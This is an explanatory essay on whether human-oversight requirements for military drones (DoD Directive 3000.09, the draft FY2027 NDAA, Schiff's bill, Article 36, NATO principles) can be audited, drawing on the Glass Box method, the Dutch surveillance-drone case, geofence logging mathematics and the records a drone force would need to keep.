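# Can human oversight requirements for military drones be enforced by audit?

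## What do human oversight requirements for military drones demand?

A military drone is an aircraft with no crew on board that an armed force uses to watch an area, guide other weapons or attack. Dozens of armed forces own drones, and both sides in Ukraine launch them in great numbers. Governments that field drones usually hold that people remain responsible for what the aircraft do. Several also require, in policy or law, that officials approve a weapon before it enters service, that an operator be able to stop it, and that the force keep certain records. Human oversight is the common name for people's duties to authorise, supervise, stop and review what a drone does.

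Someone other than the people who flew the drone must be able to establish whether a force met its oversight duty. That person works from traces such as flight paths, signed approvals, commands, times, software versions and wreckage. An audit is a check of records and conduct against stated requirements by someone who took no part in the events. Within a state, an inspector or a parliamentary committee can audit the state's own forces. When states check one another under an agreement, the process is usually called verification, and the checking state normally has much less evidence.

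### Kinds of drone and degrees of human control

A ground crew flies the American MQ-9 Reaper, the classic armed drone, over a satellite link, sometimes from another continent, fires its missiles and lands it. Many newer drones fly only once. The pilot of a small first-person-view drone steers it through its camera until it hits a vehicle or a trench. The Iranian-designed Shahed-136, which Russia has launched at Ukrainian cities, flies by itself to coordinates that someone entered beforehand. Israel's Harpy circles over an area until it detects a radar's emissions, then dives into the radar.

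The Shahed and the Harpy both fly without a pilot's help, but only the Harpy is an autonomous weapon system, meaning a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by a person. A person chooses an area and a type of target for the Harpy, and the drone then selects which radar to attack and when. The Shahed can fly unassisted for hours, but a person chooses its target.

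A person is "in the loop" if the drone cannot attack until that person orders the particular attack. A person is "on the loop" if the drone starts attacks by itself while the person watches and can stop them. Both terms describe a mode of operation, and one design may have several modes. A software update or a setting on the operator's screen can switch the same airframe between modes without a witness on the ground noticing any change. Some cases fall in between. For example, an operator marks a tank on the screen, jamming cuts the radio link, and the drone steers itself over the last kilometre. A person chose the target, but nobody could call off the attack after the link failed.

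Oversight requirements should also cover unarmed drones. Software that labels objects in a reconnaissance drone's video may put a building on a target list, and another aircraft or an artillery battery may then strike it. The officer who orders the strike relies on the software's labels. If the software mislabeled the building, an auditor who looked only at the weapon would find a signed order and a hit on the intended coordinates, but would miss the labeling error.

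### Accountability, and what it takes to enforce a rule

Official statements about drones use "responsible" and "accountable" almost interchangeably. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the public administration scholar Mark Bovens, gives accountability a narrower meaning that is more useful for audit. It defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office or a superior officer. The actor is obliged to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

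On this definition, the statement "the commander remains accountable" is incomplete without naming the person or body to whom the commander is accountable. A colonel may feel fully responsible for a strike that went wrong, but is accountable in Bovens's sense only if someone is in a position to question the colonel about it.

A hypothetical rule might forbid drones from releasing weapons outside a marked area and require a colonel to sign for each attack beforehand. Enforcing it takes five things. First, the rule must be checkable, as this one is, meaning that two competent people with the same facts would agree on whether the unit kept it. Second, there must be evidence, in this case the drone's position at release and the signed order with its time. Third, the auditor needs access to that evidence, which is more a matter of law and security clearance than of engineering. Fourth, someone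 must have the authority to make a finding, a formal conclusion from the evidence that the unit broke the rule. Fifth, the finding must have a consequence, such as disciplining the officers, grounding the system or cutting off its funding.

A force can be strong on four of these and fail on the fifth. A complete log is useless to an auditor who isn't allowed to open it, and a damning report changes little if its readers are free to ignore it. The rule comes first, though, because no data can show a breach of a requirement that any conduct would satisfy. Actual rules vary a great deal in how much conduct they exclude.

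### The American directive

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Department of Defense first issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. Its central requirement is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the ...". This does not require a person in the loop, though people often read it that way. A drone that picks its own targets can satisfy the directive if a commander made a proper decision about where, when and against what to use it. In a 2018 working paper for arms control talks in Geneva, the United States explained that "appropriate" is a flexible term, that there is no "fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment", and that the right level can differ between kinds of warfare and even between functions of the same weapon.

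Other duties in the directive are more specific. The weapon must complete its engagements within a time frame and geographic area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must stop the engagement or get further input from the operator. Its controls must give trained operators clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Many autonomous weapon systems must also pass two senior reviews. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the project before formal development, and a similar group of officials must approve it again before fielding.

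Many drones are exempt from that review. A semi-autonomous weapon, which attacks only targets a person has selected, is exempt if it has no mode that makes it an autonomous weapon system. So are some supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden or massed attack. The directive does not cover unarmed platforms or munitions that an operator guides by hand at all. On a plain reading, that excludes both reconnaissance drones and first-person-view drones that a pilot steers to impact.

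The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons is hard to audit because the claim that a drone "has no autonomous mode" covers everything its software could do. A single flight in which the drone picked its own target would disprove the claim, but even a thousand flights in which an operator pressed the button would not prove it.

In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review but not the legal review. The defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, one of the yearly laws that set military policy and spending limits, requires the department to report these waivers to Congress. The rule is modest but good for auditors, because a waiver is a dated document and they can check whether the committees received a report of it. But only someone with access to the department's own file of waivers would notice that a report was missing.

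### The Senate committee's draft for fiscal 2027

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed putting much more into statute. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) gives the fullest public account. The draft would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". The article points out that this phrase has lacked a clear definition since the directive introduced it. The draft would also require weapons to leave commanders and operators with "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force".

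The draft then elaborates on the principle. Systems must:

- allow supervision by human operators
- include methods for intervention or termination
- include fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control
- give controllers adequate monitoring data
- maintain records of target selection data and logic
- operate in compliance with international law, the rules of engagement and department policy

A new incident repository would collect data on system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the department has proposed to cut by two-thirds, would have to make sure that weapons work as expected against adversaries who adapt. The Senate Armed Services Committee's summary presents all this as codifying the existing review process.

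The committee's draft changes more than that description suggests. The directive requires a weapon's design to allow people to exercise judgement, and the draft also requires the department to ensure that personnel exercise it. Testers can examine a design on a range once for each version of the software, but auditors would have to check every attack to establish whether people exercised judgement. The bill also prohibits applying lethal force with AI or autonomous technology "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). Prohibitions are normally easy to audit, since a single violation proves a breach, but an auditor could not say what would violate this one because its key phrase is undefined.

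As of 8 December 2026 none of this had become law. The committee sent its text to the full Senate on 15 June as *Senate Bill 4784* (U.S. Senate, 2026). Section 1647 covers policy on acquiring autonomous weapons and AI capabilities, and section 1653 covers human oversight of the use of force. On 23 July senators withdrew a motion to take up the bill, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50 (2026). The House version instead orders updates to the department's policy on AI and autonomous weapons, as Inside Unmanned Systems reported in *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. By mid-October the full House had passed its version, but the Senate still had only the committee's, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

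The House Armed Services Committee released the final text of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 8 December, according to *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (Smith, 2026). Both chambers still had to pass the bill, and the president had to sign it. The committee's June wording will bind the department only where the enacted version keeps it. Until the bill is enacted, the directive and the fiscal 2026 act are the rules in force.

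### A bill with more checkable wording

A week before the committee reported its bill, Senator Adam Schiff introduced a more precisely worded one in the U.S. Senate, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to generate, prioritise, recommend or engage targets. Such a weapon would have to complete its engagements within a designated time frame, in a designated area and against a designated set of targets. If it could not, it would have to stop the engagement until the operator and commander had reconsidered it. It could not widen its own limits without explicit human authorisation. If an uncrewed platform's communications were degraded or lost, it could select and engage only targets that an authorised operator had selected beforehand.

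An auditor can check most of this. Comparing the drone's track with the designated area takes little judgment once both are available. The bill is also more exacting about records, which must cover target selection data, decision logic and the human operators' actions in enough detail "to enable post-engagement review of compliance". Under that test, a record is itself a breach if a reviewer cannot tell from it whether the unit complied.

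The bill's provisions on individual accountability are weaker. The department must identify a designated commander as accountable for each engagement "or class of engagements". The bill defines that commander as the highest-ranking commissioned officer in the chain of command with operational or administrative authority over the weapon. Read literally, this could be a general far from the operation, and one name could cover a month of attacks. An auditor would therefore learn little from seeing that a commander had been named.

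The bill also requires technologies and data sources to be auditable, "to the greatest extent possible", by department personnel with the necessary clearance. In Bovens's terms, the forum for this part of the bill is within the organisation that is the actor. Such an audit can still be useful, since armed forces do investigate and punish their own members. But the provision by itself doesn't give courts, journalists or other governments anything to inspect.

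### International rules and NATO policy

The oldest binding rule that applies to new drones is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 36 requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it reviews the legality of its weapons under its own policy.

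An Article 36 review assesses a weapon and its expected use before the weapon is used in war, so it doesn't establish whether a particular attack was lawful. In its 2006 guide to weapons reviews, the International Committee of the Red Cross accepts that states have no obligation to publish their findings. An auditor working within a state could still use the reviews to check drone software, which can change from one month to the next. Under the guide, a weapon counts as new if a modification alters its function. If the force had kept dated records of its legal reviews and software versions, an auditor could compare them to find out whether a unit had flown a function nobody had reviewed.

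States have discussed rules for autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as incendiaries and blinding lasers. A group of governmental experts conducts the talks and decides by consensus. In its 2023 report, the group agreed that states should, when necessary, limit the types of targets an autonomous weapon can engage, and the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operation. An auditor could check these limits once a force had written them down for a given mission. But the report is not binding, and it gives no state a right to see another's limits. The May 2025 version of the "rolling text", the group's working draft of a future instrument, used a much looser standard, "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

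The convention's review conference met in Geneva in November 2026 and continued work on an instrument, without a mandate to negotiate binding law. States therefore do not yet have an agreed rule to audit each other against, and evidence is also difficult to obtain.

The non-binding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy does cover records. The United States launched it in 2023, and more than fifty states have endorsed it. It holds that the methods, data sources and documentation behind military AI should be "transparent to and auditable by their relevant defense personnel". Like Schiff's bill, it keeps auditing within the defense establishment.

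NATO's policy is broadly similar. The alliance adopted six principles of responsible use with its AI strategy in October 2021. One, "explainability and traceability", calls for applications that are "appropriately understandable and transparent", including through review methods and procedures. Another provides that "clear human responsibility shall apply in order to ensure accountability". A third, on governability, is more concrete and includes the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. NATO itself owns only a handful of drones, all unarmed surveillance aircraft, so the principles' effect depends mainly on how member states apply them. The principles do not specify which records a member should keep, or for how long.

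### Which requirements could an auditor check?

Some of the requirements can be checked as written. Others could be checked if someone supplied a number, a list or a deadline. For the rest, no auditor could determine from any record whether a force complied.

| Group | Requirement | Where it stands | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable as written | Senior officials approve the weapon before development and before fielding | Directive 3000.09 | Signed approvals that predate each step |
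| Checkable as written | The department reports waivers to Congress | Fiscal 2026 act | A report for every waiver on file |
| Checkable as written | The state reviews the legality of a new weapon | Article 36 | A completed review |
| Checkable once made specific | Operators can supervise and stop the system | Senate Bill 4784 | A limit on drones per operator and on the delay of a stop command |
| Checkable once made specific | The system keeps records of target selection data and logic | Senate Bill 4784 | A list of data fields and a retention period |
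| Checkable once made specific | The attack stays within set limits of time, area and target | Schiff's bill | Limits on file before take-off |
| Not checkable as written | People exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Directive 3000.09, Senate Bill 4784 | Nothing, for lack of a threshold |
| Not checkable as written | People keep "ultimate human responsibility" | Senate Bill 4784 | Nothing, because no conduct would contradict it |

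Everything in the first group is paperwork about a weapon. An auditor could confirm all three items for a given drone without learning how anyone used it on a particular day. The auditor would also be checking only that the paperwork exists, since a careless legal review counts as completed just as a thorough one does. Only the other two groups contain requirements that apply to an actual attack.

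The main thing the middle group lacks is detail. For example, the requirement to "include methods for intervention or termination" sets no limit on how long a stop command may take to reach the drone. A command that takes four seconds can stop a drone that is a minute from its target, but not one in the last three seconds of its dive. Someone who knows the weapon could set a limit in an afternoon, and a tester could then measure whether the drone meets it. The rule in Schiff's bill about "degraded" communications has the same gap, since every radio link is degraded to some extent.

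The requirement of "appropriate" judgement is different, because more data would not make it auditable. Suppose an operator supervises twelve drones, each drone proposes one target within ten minutes, and the operator approves each proposal after about eight seconds. The log is complete and undisputed. A critic will object that eight seconds is hardly enough to look at the picture. The air force may reply that the targets were armoured vehicles in open country, that the commander had studied the area all morning, and that the operator had little left to decide. They agree on the facts but disagree about what counts as appropriate, and the directive gives no standard beyond the word itself. The department that flies the drones also decides what the word means, so any forum reviewing the department's conduct would have to apply the department's own standard.

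"Ultimate human responsibility" fails for another reason. It assigns people a status without requiring them to do anything. A government can always meet this requirement by declaring that some officer was responsible, whatever happened in the attack.

A serious argument for leaving "appropriate" undefined is that the time available for human judgment varies widely. The crew of a ship under missile attack has seconds to react, while the planners of a strike on a building may have days. A fixed minimum of, say, thirty seconds' scrutiny would prevent the ship's crew from responding in time and would be far too lax for the planned strike. Other areas of law also use open terms. Courts routinely apply "reasonable care", and the law of armed conflict requires "feasible" precautions to spare civilians.

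This defence is right about fixed minimums across all weapons, but the comparison with the courts weakens it. "Reasonable care" is usable because judges have applied it publicly in thousands of cases, so a lawyer with a new case can find similar ones. No comparable body of decisions exists for "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the senior reviews take place in private. Without published decisions, an outsider cannot learn what level of judgement officials accepted for each weapon, and an inspector inside the department has precedents only if someone recorded the reasons.

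The reviews could still supply the definition that the directive lacks. Officials who approve a drone could define appropriate judgement for that drone by stating in the approval how many aircraft one operator may supervise, how recent the last look at the target must be, and which kinds of target need a fresh order. These rules would differ between a ship's defences and a planned strike, as defenders of the open wording want. The auditor would then check conduct against the approval and would not have to interpret the word "appropriate". Somebody would still have to derive the rules from the principle in steps that others can follow and dispute, which the Glass Box method of Aler Tubella and colleagues is meant to provide.

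## How is a principle turned into a constraint that can be observed?

Nobody can measure "appropriate" judgement directly, so someone has to decide what to measure instead. The Glass Box method breaks that decision into written steps. Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues (2019), in *Governance by Glass-Box*, designed it for AI systems whose workings an inspector cannot see or could not follow. The inspector checks only the system's inputs and outputs. If both stay within set limits, the inspector may say that the system respected a value such as fairness, under an interpretation that people wrote down beforehand.

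Turning a principle into an observable constraint takes two stages. People first translate the principle into requirements (interpretation), then test whether the system met them (observation).

### From a value to a requirement

A value such as privacy is something worth protecting, but it doesn't rule out any particular conduct. A norm makes some kind of conduct mandatory or forbidden. A requirement is narrower still. It concerns only inputs and outputs, and somebody can test it.

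Statements of the form "X counts as Y in context C" connect the levels. For example, a signature counts as consent in the context of a contract. Aler Tubella and colleagues use the example of software that decides on mortgages. They suggest that, for a bank's customer, handing over only the personal information that the tax agency already has could count as respecting privacy. The requirement is then that the software receives no other kind of data. An inspector can check this from the list of input fields without knowing how the software weighs a salary. Following the chain back up from a rule gives the reason for it, which in this case is that the bank restricts the fields to protect privacy.

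Fairness leaves more room for choice. It might mean fairness between bank and customer, between one customer and another, or between this year's customers and last year's. One possible norm is that a mortgage counts as affordable, and the bank should grant it, if monthly payments stay below 30% of the customer's expected income. Aler Tubella and colleagues want anyone who thinks the 30% figure is wrong to be able to see where it was introduced. They do not defend the figure itself.

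An invented chain for a drone has the same structure. Suppose an air force decides that, for reconnaissance flights over its own training area, a flight had human oversight if an officer authorised the route, the drone kept to its limits, and someone other than the operator reviewed the flight:

oversight = authorised AND within limits AND reviewed

The requirement under "authorised" might be a signed approval that names the route file and is timestamped before take-off. An auditor can check this in a minute. This chain from principle to requirement applies only in its context, so the air force would need a different one for flights over a foreign city.

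A "counts as" statement records a decision, so no test can confirm it. The auditor can establish that the officer signed at 06:40 and the drone took off at 07:10, but not whether a signature half an hour before take-off counts as oversight. That remains open to argument, though the method gives critics a specific statement to dispute, which the American directive's phrase about appropriate judgement does not.

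### From a requirement to a finding

In the observation stage, the auditor tests each requirement at least once, using either a yes-or-no check or a statistical analysis of many cases. The auditor marks each requirement true or false, then works back up the chain to the principle. In the invented example, a missing review makes "reviewed" false, which makes "oversight" false even if the drone flew perfectly. The auditor also reports which requirement failed.

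Aler Tubella and colleagues adopt two conditions for calling a norm enforceable. A machine must be able to verify it with the time and resources available, and the check must be quick and use few enough resources to run at any moment. Some norms are easy to build into a system but hard to monitor. A bank can train a neural network on its past decisions so that it treats similar customers alike, but to confirm that it does, an inspector has to define "similar" and compare each decision with many others. Drone rules also vary in how hard they are to monitor. The track of one flight can show whether the drone crossed a boundary, but an operator's habit of approving whatever the software proposes shows up only over many flights.

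The limits can also be too tight or too loose. A cap on mortgage interest at one and a half times the central bank's rate works in ordinary years but becomes absurd when that rate falls to zero, because lenders could then charge no interest. A drone limited to a corridor 50 m wide around its planned route would commit a breach whenever it swerved to avoid another aircraft, while one limited only to a whole province would hardly ever commit one.

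### The method applied to drones

Verdiesen, Aler Tubella and Dignum (2021), in *Integrating Comprehensive Human Oversight in Drone Deployment*, adapted the method to autonomous drones. Their norms apply to the operators as well as the machine. They treat the drone's internal logic as hidden from the auditor, because manufacturers often keep their software secret and the officers who use the results may lack the training to follow it. They also restrict the checks to procedures before and after the flight, and assume no contact with the drone during it, because jamming or a failed link may cut contact off.

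They combine the method with an oversight framework that Verdiesen and Dignum had developed earlier with the philosopher Filippo Santoni de Sio. The framework is a grid of three layers, each with one cell for before, one for during and one for after deployment. The technical layer covers the machine's inputs, feedback and outputs, the socio-technical layer covers the people who operate the machine, and the governance layer covers the institutions that supervise those people. In her doctoral thesis, *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2024), Verdiesen filled the grid with the instruments that Dutch forces use for conventional weapons.

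| Layer | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Mission mandate from the UN or NATO | Targeting process | Report to parliament, sometimes a second review after five years |
| Socio-technical | Rules of engagement | Forward air controller | After-action report, sent through the military police to prosecutors |
| Technical | Weapon control status | Guidance in flight, if the weapon has it | Battle damage assessment |

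An autonomous drone leaves the middle cell empty. People still set its goal, but the drone chooses how to reach it, and no controller directs those choices in flight. Verdiesen and colleagues identify this as one of two gaps. The other is in the governance layer, where their literature study found no process for institutions to oversee a system during deployment. The thesis qualifies this second gap, because Dutch forces do have a process at that point, a six-phase targeting cycle that runs from the commander's intent to an assessment of the results. But the armed forces run it themselves, no independent body monitors it, and a military court would hear of a violation only afterwards.

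Verdiesen and colleagues propose the Glass Box method to fill both gaps, and their diagram places its observation stage in the "during" column. In their own case, however, a person compares the drone's track with the norms after the drone has landed. This improves the account of the flight but leaves both gaps open while the drone is in the air. The thesis still lists a governance instrument for the deployment phase as crucial future work.

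An onboard monitor could do more, and it doesn't need access to the drone's control software. In *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2020) wrote a boundary rule as code for a large unmanned research helicopter at the German Aerospace Center. The code runs on a separate chip that reads sensor data from the aircraft's logger. The chip checks all twelve sides of the permitted area for crossings in parallel, with an estimated peak power draw of under two watts. If the helicopter crosses a side, the alarm can start a countermeasure such as a return to base. Such a monitor can stop a drone from straying when nobody can reach it, but it enforces only limits that someone chose before take-off.

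### A surveillance flight in the Dutch case

The drone in the 2021 case is unarmed and flies by itself over an area where troops will deploy, gathering intelligence with a camera. It must stay inside its area of operations, keep out of a restricted operating zone and avoid an electronic warfare threat, a place where an opponent may jam its signals. These norms come from existing practice at the Dutch Ministry of Defence, so the case starts from norms instead of deriving them from values. Each norm becomes a set of coordinates, and after the flight somebody compares the drone's track with them.

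The last of the three norms is harder to audit than the others, although all three look alike on a map. A commander draws the area of operations, so its edge is certain, but intelligence staff can only estimate how far a jammer reaches, and its crew may move it after the drone takes off. A drone out of contact cannot receive an updated boundary. A fair rule would therefore use the boundary on file at take-off, and the auditor would need that version of the file. Jamming can also disrupt satellite navigation, so the drone's position record is likely to be least reliable near the jammer.

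Verdiesen and colleagues model the procedure around the flight as a Coloured Petri Net, a type of diagram used to study processes in which several things happen at once. Circles, called "places", stand for conditions such as "map available". Boxes, called "transitions", stand for events such as calculating the flight path. A marker called a token sits in a place when its condition holds. A transition can occur only when every place that feeds it holds a token. When it occurs, it removes those tokens and puts new ones in the places it leads to. "Coloured" means that the tokens carry data, such as which drone or mission they represent.

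Before the flight, the net checks that there is a map and that the camera can work in the current weather. A missing map leads to a request for one, and bad weather sends the mission back to planning. The three norms apply next. If staff do not know the boundaries of the area of operations, they have to ask for them before the net allows a flight path. The next steps are approval, a request for a drone, the flight, and the drone's return to the pool. If the approving officer refuses, staff have to resolve the reason before the process can continue.

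After landing, one check covers the three norms while another compares the path flown with the path planned. Both results go into a debrief report, and staff can treat any breach as a lesson for the next mission.

The order of events is the most useful part of the model for an auditor. Suppose a squadron's records show that a drone left the pool at 09:12 and that the officer approved the mission at 09:20. A replay of those events through the net would stop at the request for a drone, because the approval token would not exist yet. Verdiesen and colleagues ran simulated missions, which follow the net by construction, rather than replaying real records. Their kind of simulation can expose a dead end in a procedure, but it cannot show whether a squadron follows the procedure.

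### An invented example: flying past a restricted zone

The rule "Do not cross the restricted zone" doesn't specify what counts as crossing when the evidence is a list of points. Suppose the zone is a circle with a radius of 2 km and a drone flies past at a steady 25 m/s. Its log records one position, or fix, every 10 seconds, so consecutive fixes are 250 m apart, and none of them is inside the zone.

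The drone may still have cut across the edge of the zone between fixes. For straight flight, the worst case is two consecutive fixes exactly on the circle, which makes the path between them a chord. A line from the centre of the zone to the middle of the chord forms a right-angled triangle with half the chord (125 m) and a radius (2,000 m), so the line is √(2000² − 125²), or about 1,996 m, long. The drone would then have been about 4 m inside the zone at its deepest point. With one fix every 60 seconds, half the chord is 750 m and the line is about 1,854 m long, so the drone could have gone about 146 m into the zone with no fix recorded there.

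For a zone of radius R, a speed v and an interval t between fixes, the depth of the cut is

R − √(R² − (vt/2)²)

which is close to (vt)²/8R when the interval is short. The depth therefore grows with the square of the interval. Logging a sixth as often makes the possible cut almost forty times as deep.

An auditor who tested only the position fixes would pass both flights. If a drone flies straight, the auditor can catch it crossing the zone by also testing the line between each pair of consecutive fixes, as *PLA for Drone RID Frames via Motion Estimation and Consistency Verification* (2026) does with the identification messages that drones broadcast. But a drone could also turn into the zone and leave it before the next fix.

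*AliDrone* (Liu, Hojjati and colleagues, 2018) introduced a stricter test for civilian drones and no-fly zones. Between two fixes, a drone could have reached a point only if the distance from the first fix to that point, plus the distance from there to the second fix, is no more than the drone's top speed multiplied by the time elapsed. These points fill an ellipse with the fixes as its foci. The drone passes only if none of the ellipses drawn from its log touches the zone. The last column of the table applies this test to the invented drone, assuming a top speed of 40 m/s. Both fixes again lie on the edge of the zone.

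| Time between fixes | Distance between fixes | Deepest cut in straight flight | Deepest possible entry at up to 40 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 25 m | 4 cm | 16 m |
| 10 seconds | 250 m | 4 m | 160 m |
| 60 seconds | 1,500 m | 146 m | 1,083 m |

Whoever writes the rule therefore has to set the logging interval as well as the boundary, and decide who bears the burden of proof when the log is inconclusive. Liu and colleagues put it on the operator, so a log that cannot show the drone stayed out of the zone counts as a violation. That would be harsh with one position fix a minute, because the drone in the invented example could pass 500 m outside the zone and its operator could not prove it. The problem is easy to solve by logging more often near a zone, as the AliDrone system does. A military auditor would find it harder to establish the drone's top speed. Liu and colleagues could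 use the American legal limit of 100 mph for civilian drones, but an air force may keep the performance of its aircraft secret.

Measurement error sets a further limit. Satellite navigation is often wrong by a few metres, so a recorded 4 m incursion may not have happened. The plotted path of the German helicopter's reconnaissance mission briefly crosses the fence several times, and Baumeister and colleagues name faulty position estimates as a possible reason. Their monitor raises an alarm when the satellite position and the position calculated from the accelerometer differ by more than half a metre. The geofence code in *Type-safe Monitoring of Parameterized Streams* (2026) takes the receiver's own accuracy estimates as inputs and includes a margin for being close to the fence. These measures assume that positions are not falsified, and outside radio checks do not always catch falsified ones.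 In *RSS-Based Verification of Drone Remote ID Position Claims with Unknown Transmit Power* (2026), a ring of receivers could not verify the claimed position of a drone hovering near the centre.

A better rule might require the drone to record its position every second, and require that no straight line between consecutive positions come within 2,050 m of the zone's centre. If a gap in the record exceeded two seconds, the unit would have to show that the drone could not have entered the zone during the gap. The extra 50 m allows for 10 m of position error and the 40 m that this drone could stray from the line and return within two seconds. Two auditors with the same log should reach the same answer under this rule.

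### Did the Dutch case show that the rules are enforceable?

According to its abstract, the 2021 paper shows the framework's "enforceability in the real case of military surveillance drones". The three norms are enforceable in the Glass Box method's narrow sense, since checking a track against a boundary takes little time or money. But that standard is easy to meet, and the norms come from a ministry that already used them.

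The paper does not show enforceability in the ordinary sense of the word. No drone flew for the study. The researchers built the model from conversations with Dutch defence experts and an American handbook on military drones. They call it a "toy example", leave the post-flight evaluation to be done by hand, and say that experts still need to evaluate the concept. The model also assumes that a complete and truthful track will be available after landing, which a unit with something to hide would be least likely to supply.

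The model is also weak on accountability. In the thesis's version of the case, the forum is the mission debrief and the actor is the drone. Bovens's definition requires an actor who can explain and justify their conduct, which the officer who approved the route can do but a drone cannot. A debrief by the unit that flew the mission is also not an audit, though it would become one if an inspector from outside the unit received the report and the track and could reopen the question.

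Verdiesen's thesis did go back to the step that the 2021 case had skipped, using an online panel of experts on autonomous weapons. Of the 33 people invited, 14 joined, and the panel produced 12 usable sets of answers. The experts considered a scenario in which an armed drone, protecting soldiers who are clearing bombs from a road, detects movement behind a rock. The drone's options ranged from warning the soldiers to attacking without asking anyone. The panel ranked the warning first and a request for permission to attack second. After a discussion of values, only two options, both automatic attacks, swapped places in the group's ranking. Verdiesen concludes that such discussions change people's perceptions, but a single swap in a group of twelve, with no comparison group, is weak evidence for that.

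Some of the options the panel considered stated that the drone had identified the people behind the rock with 99% confidence. A computer vision specialist thought 99% was too uncertain and no improvement, while military participants took it as a sign of greater reliability. People can therefore agree to a precise, testable requirement and still hold different beliefs about what it guarantees.

The panel identified safety, accountability, proportionality and several other values as relevant, but Verdiesen did not translate them into the norms that the Petri net starts from. Verdiesen is convinced that the translation is possible but says that its extent needs research. Two outside experts reviewed the panel's results and found them usable, but the thesis does not validate the model. It proposes evaluating the model through an automated search of every state the net can reach and a review by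 people who plan drone missions, but reports neither, citing a lack of time.

*Let it RAIN for Social Good* (2022) builds on the method in a framework for responsible AI in general, not just military AI. It also argues that the method's focus on measurable requirements limits it to technical compliance, although an AI system also includes the people and institutions around it. The 2021 adaptation partly addresses this criticism because it sets requirements for operators as well as machines. The rest of the criticism still holds, because a crew can learn to satisfy a test without serving its purpose.

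### Which constraints carry over to armed drones?

An auditor can check limits on where and when a drone may release a weapon much as they check limits on where and when it may fly, needing only the position and time of release in addition to the flight track. They can check approval before an attack in the same way as approval before a flight, as long as the order identifies the target and not just the mission.

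Numerical criteria for targets are harder to turn into observable constraints. In an invented example from Verdiesen, the same armed drone must be 99% confident that three people behind a rock belong to an opposing group before it attacks them. After the attack, a review finds that the software was 100% confident about two of them and 97% confident about the third. The software had applied the threshold to the average, which was exactly 99%. A reviewer with all three figures could see the problem from outside, but explaining it took an audit of the technical requirements. Adding "for each person" would have closed the loophole, but the confidence figure would still be the software's own estimate, which could be wrong. An auditor who treats the drone as opaque can confirm that the figure met the threshold, but not that the people belonged to the opposing group.

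The surveillance case has a similar gap, since none of the three Dutch norms concerns the drone's pictures. Verdiesen and colleagues do say a force should require human review of the data, and such a norm might matter more to the people on the ground than one about the flight path.

The Glass Box method is hard to apply to proportionality. The law of armed conflict forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. Because the test depends on expectations, the number of deaths is not enough to show whether an attack was proportionate. Civilians may die in a carefully planned attack because nobody could have known they were there, or survive a reckless one by luck. Harm and advantage also have no common unit. Finally, the method works best when people can fix the context in advance,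 but a proportionality judgement may change within a minute if, for example, a bus turns into the street.

Parts of the proportionality judgement can still become requirements. A force can demand a written estimate of civilian harm before each planned attack, a statement of the expected advantage, a fresh look at the target within a set number of minutes, and approval from a more senior officer if the estimate exceeds a set figure. An auditor can check all of these, and a missing estimate would be good evidence that nobody weighed the harm against the advantage. Completed paperwork is much weaker evidence that an attack was proportionate, and a rule that it "counts as" proportionality would be badly flawed, because a unit could meet every requirement for an attack that a court would call excessive.

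## What records would an auditor need, and do drones keep them?

To check that an officer approved a target before a drone attacked it, an auditor may need a signed order from a headquarters, the drone's record of when it released the weapon, and evidence that both refer to the same target. To check other requirements, an auditor needs records that people made years before the flight or weeks after it.

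| Requirement | Record | Usual holder | What a gap would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials tested and approved the weapon | Test reports, legal review and signed approvals that name the software version | Defence ministry, test office, manufacturer | Perhaps nobody examined the version that flew |
| The operator was trained | Qualifications for this drone and this software, with dates | Unit or training school | The operator may not have known how to stop the drone |
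| An officer authorised the mission | Signed order with area, times and route file | Headquarters | The unit may have flown without authority |
| An officer approved the target | Order that identifies the target, with the intelligence and harm estimate behind it | Headquarters or targeting staff | Nobody can tell who chose the target, or when |
| Software suggestions got a human check | Log of the target-recommendation system | Headquarters or a software contractor | The software may have chosen the target in practice |
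| The operator had enough information | Video and data as they appeared on the screen | Control station | The auditor cannot know what the operator could have seen |
| A person ordered the attack | Commands with times and identities | Control station | The drone may have attacked by itself |
| A person could stop the attack | Link status in each direction, stop commands sent and received | Control station and drone | The power to intervene may have existed only on paper |
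| The drone flew approved software | Versions, settings and mode at take-off | Maintenance staff | The test reports may describe a different drone |
| The attack stayed within its limits | Time and position of weapon release | Drone | The auditor cannot place the attack inside or outside the limits |
| Someone reviewed the attack | Damage assessment and after-action report, with the reviewer's name | Unit and its superiors | The unit may have repeated a mistake that nobody noticed |

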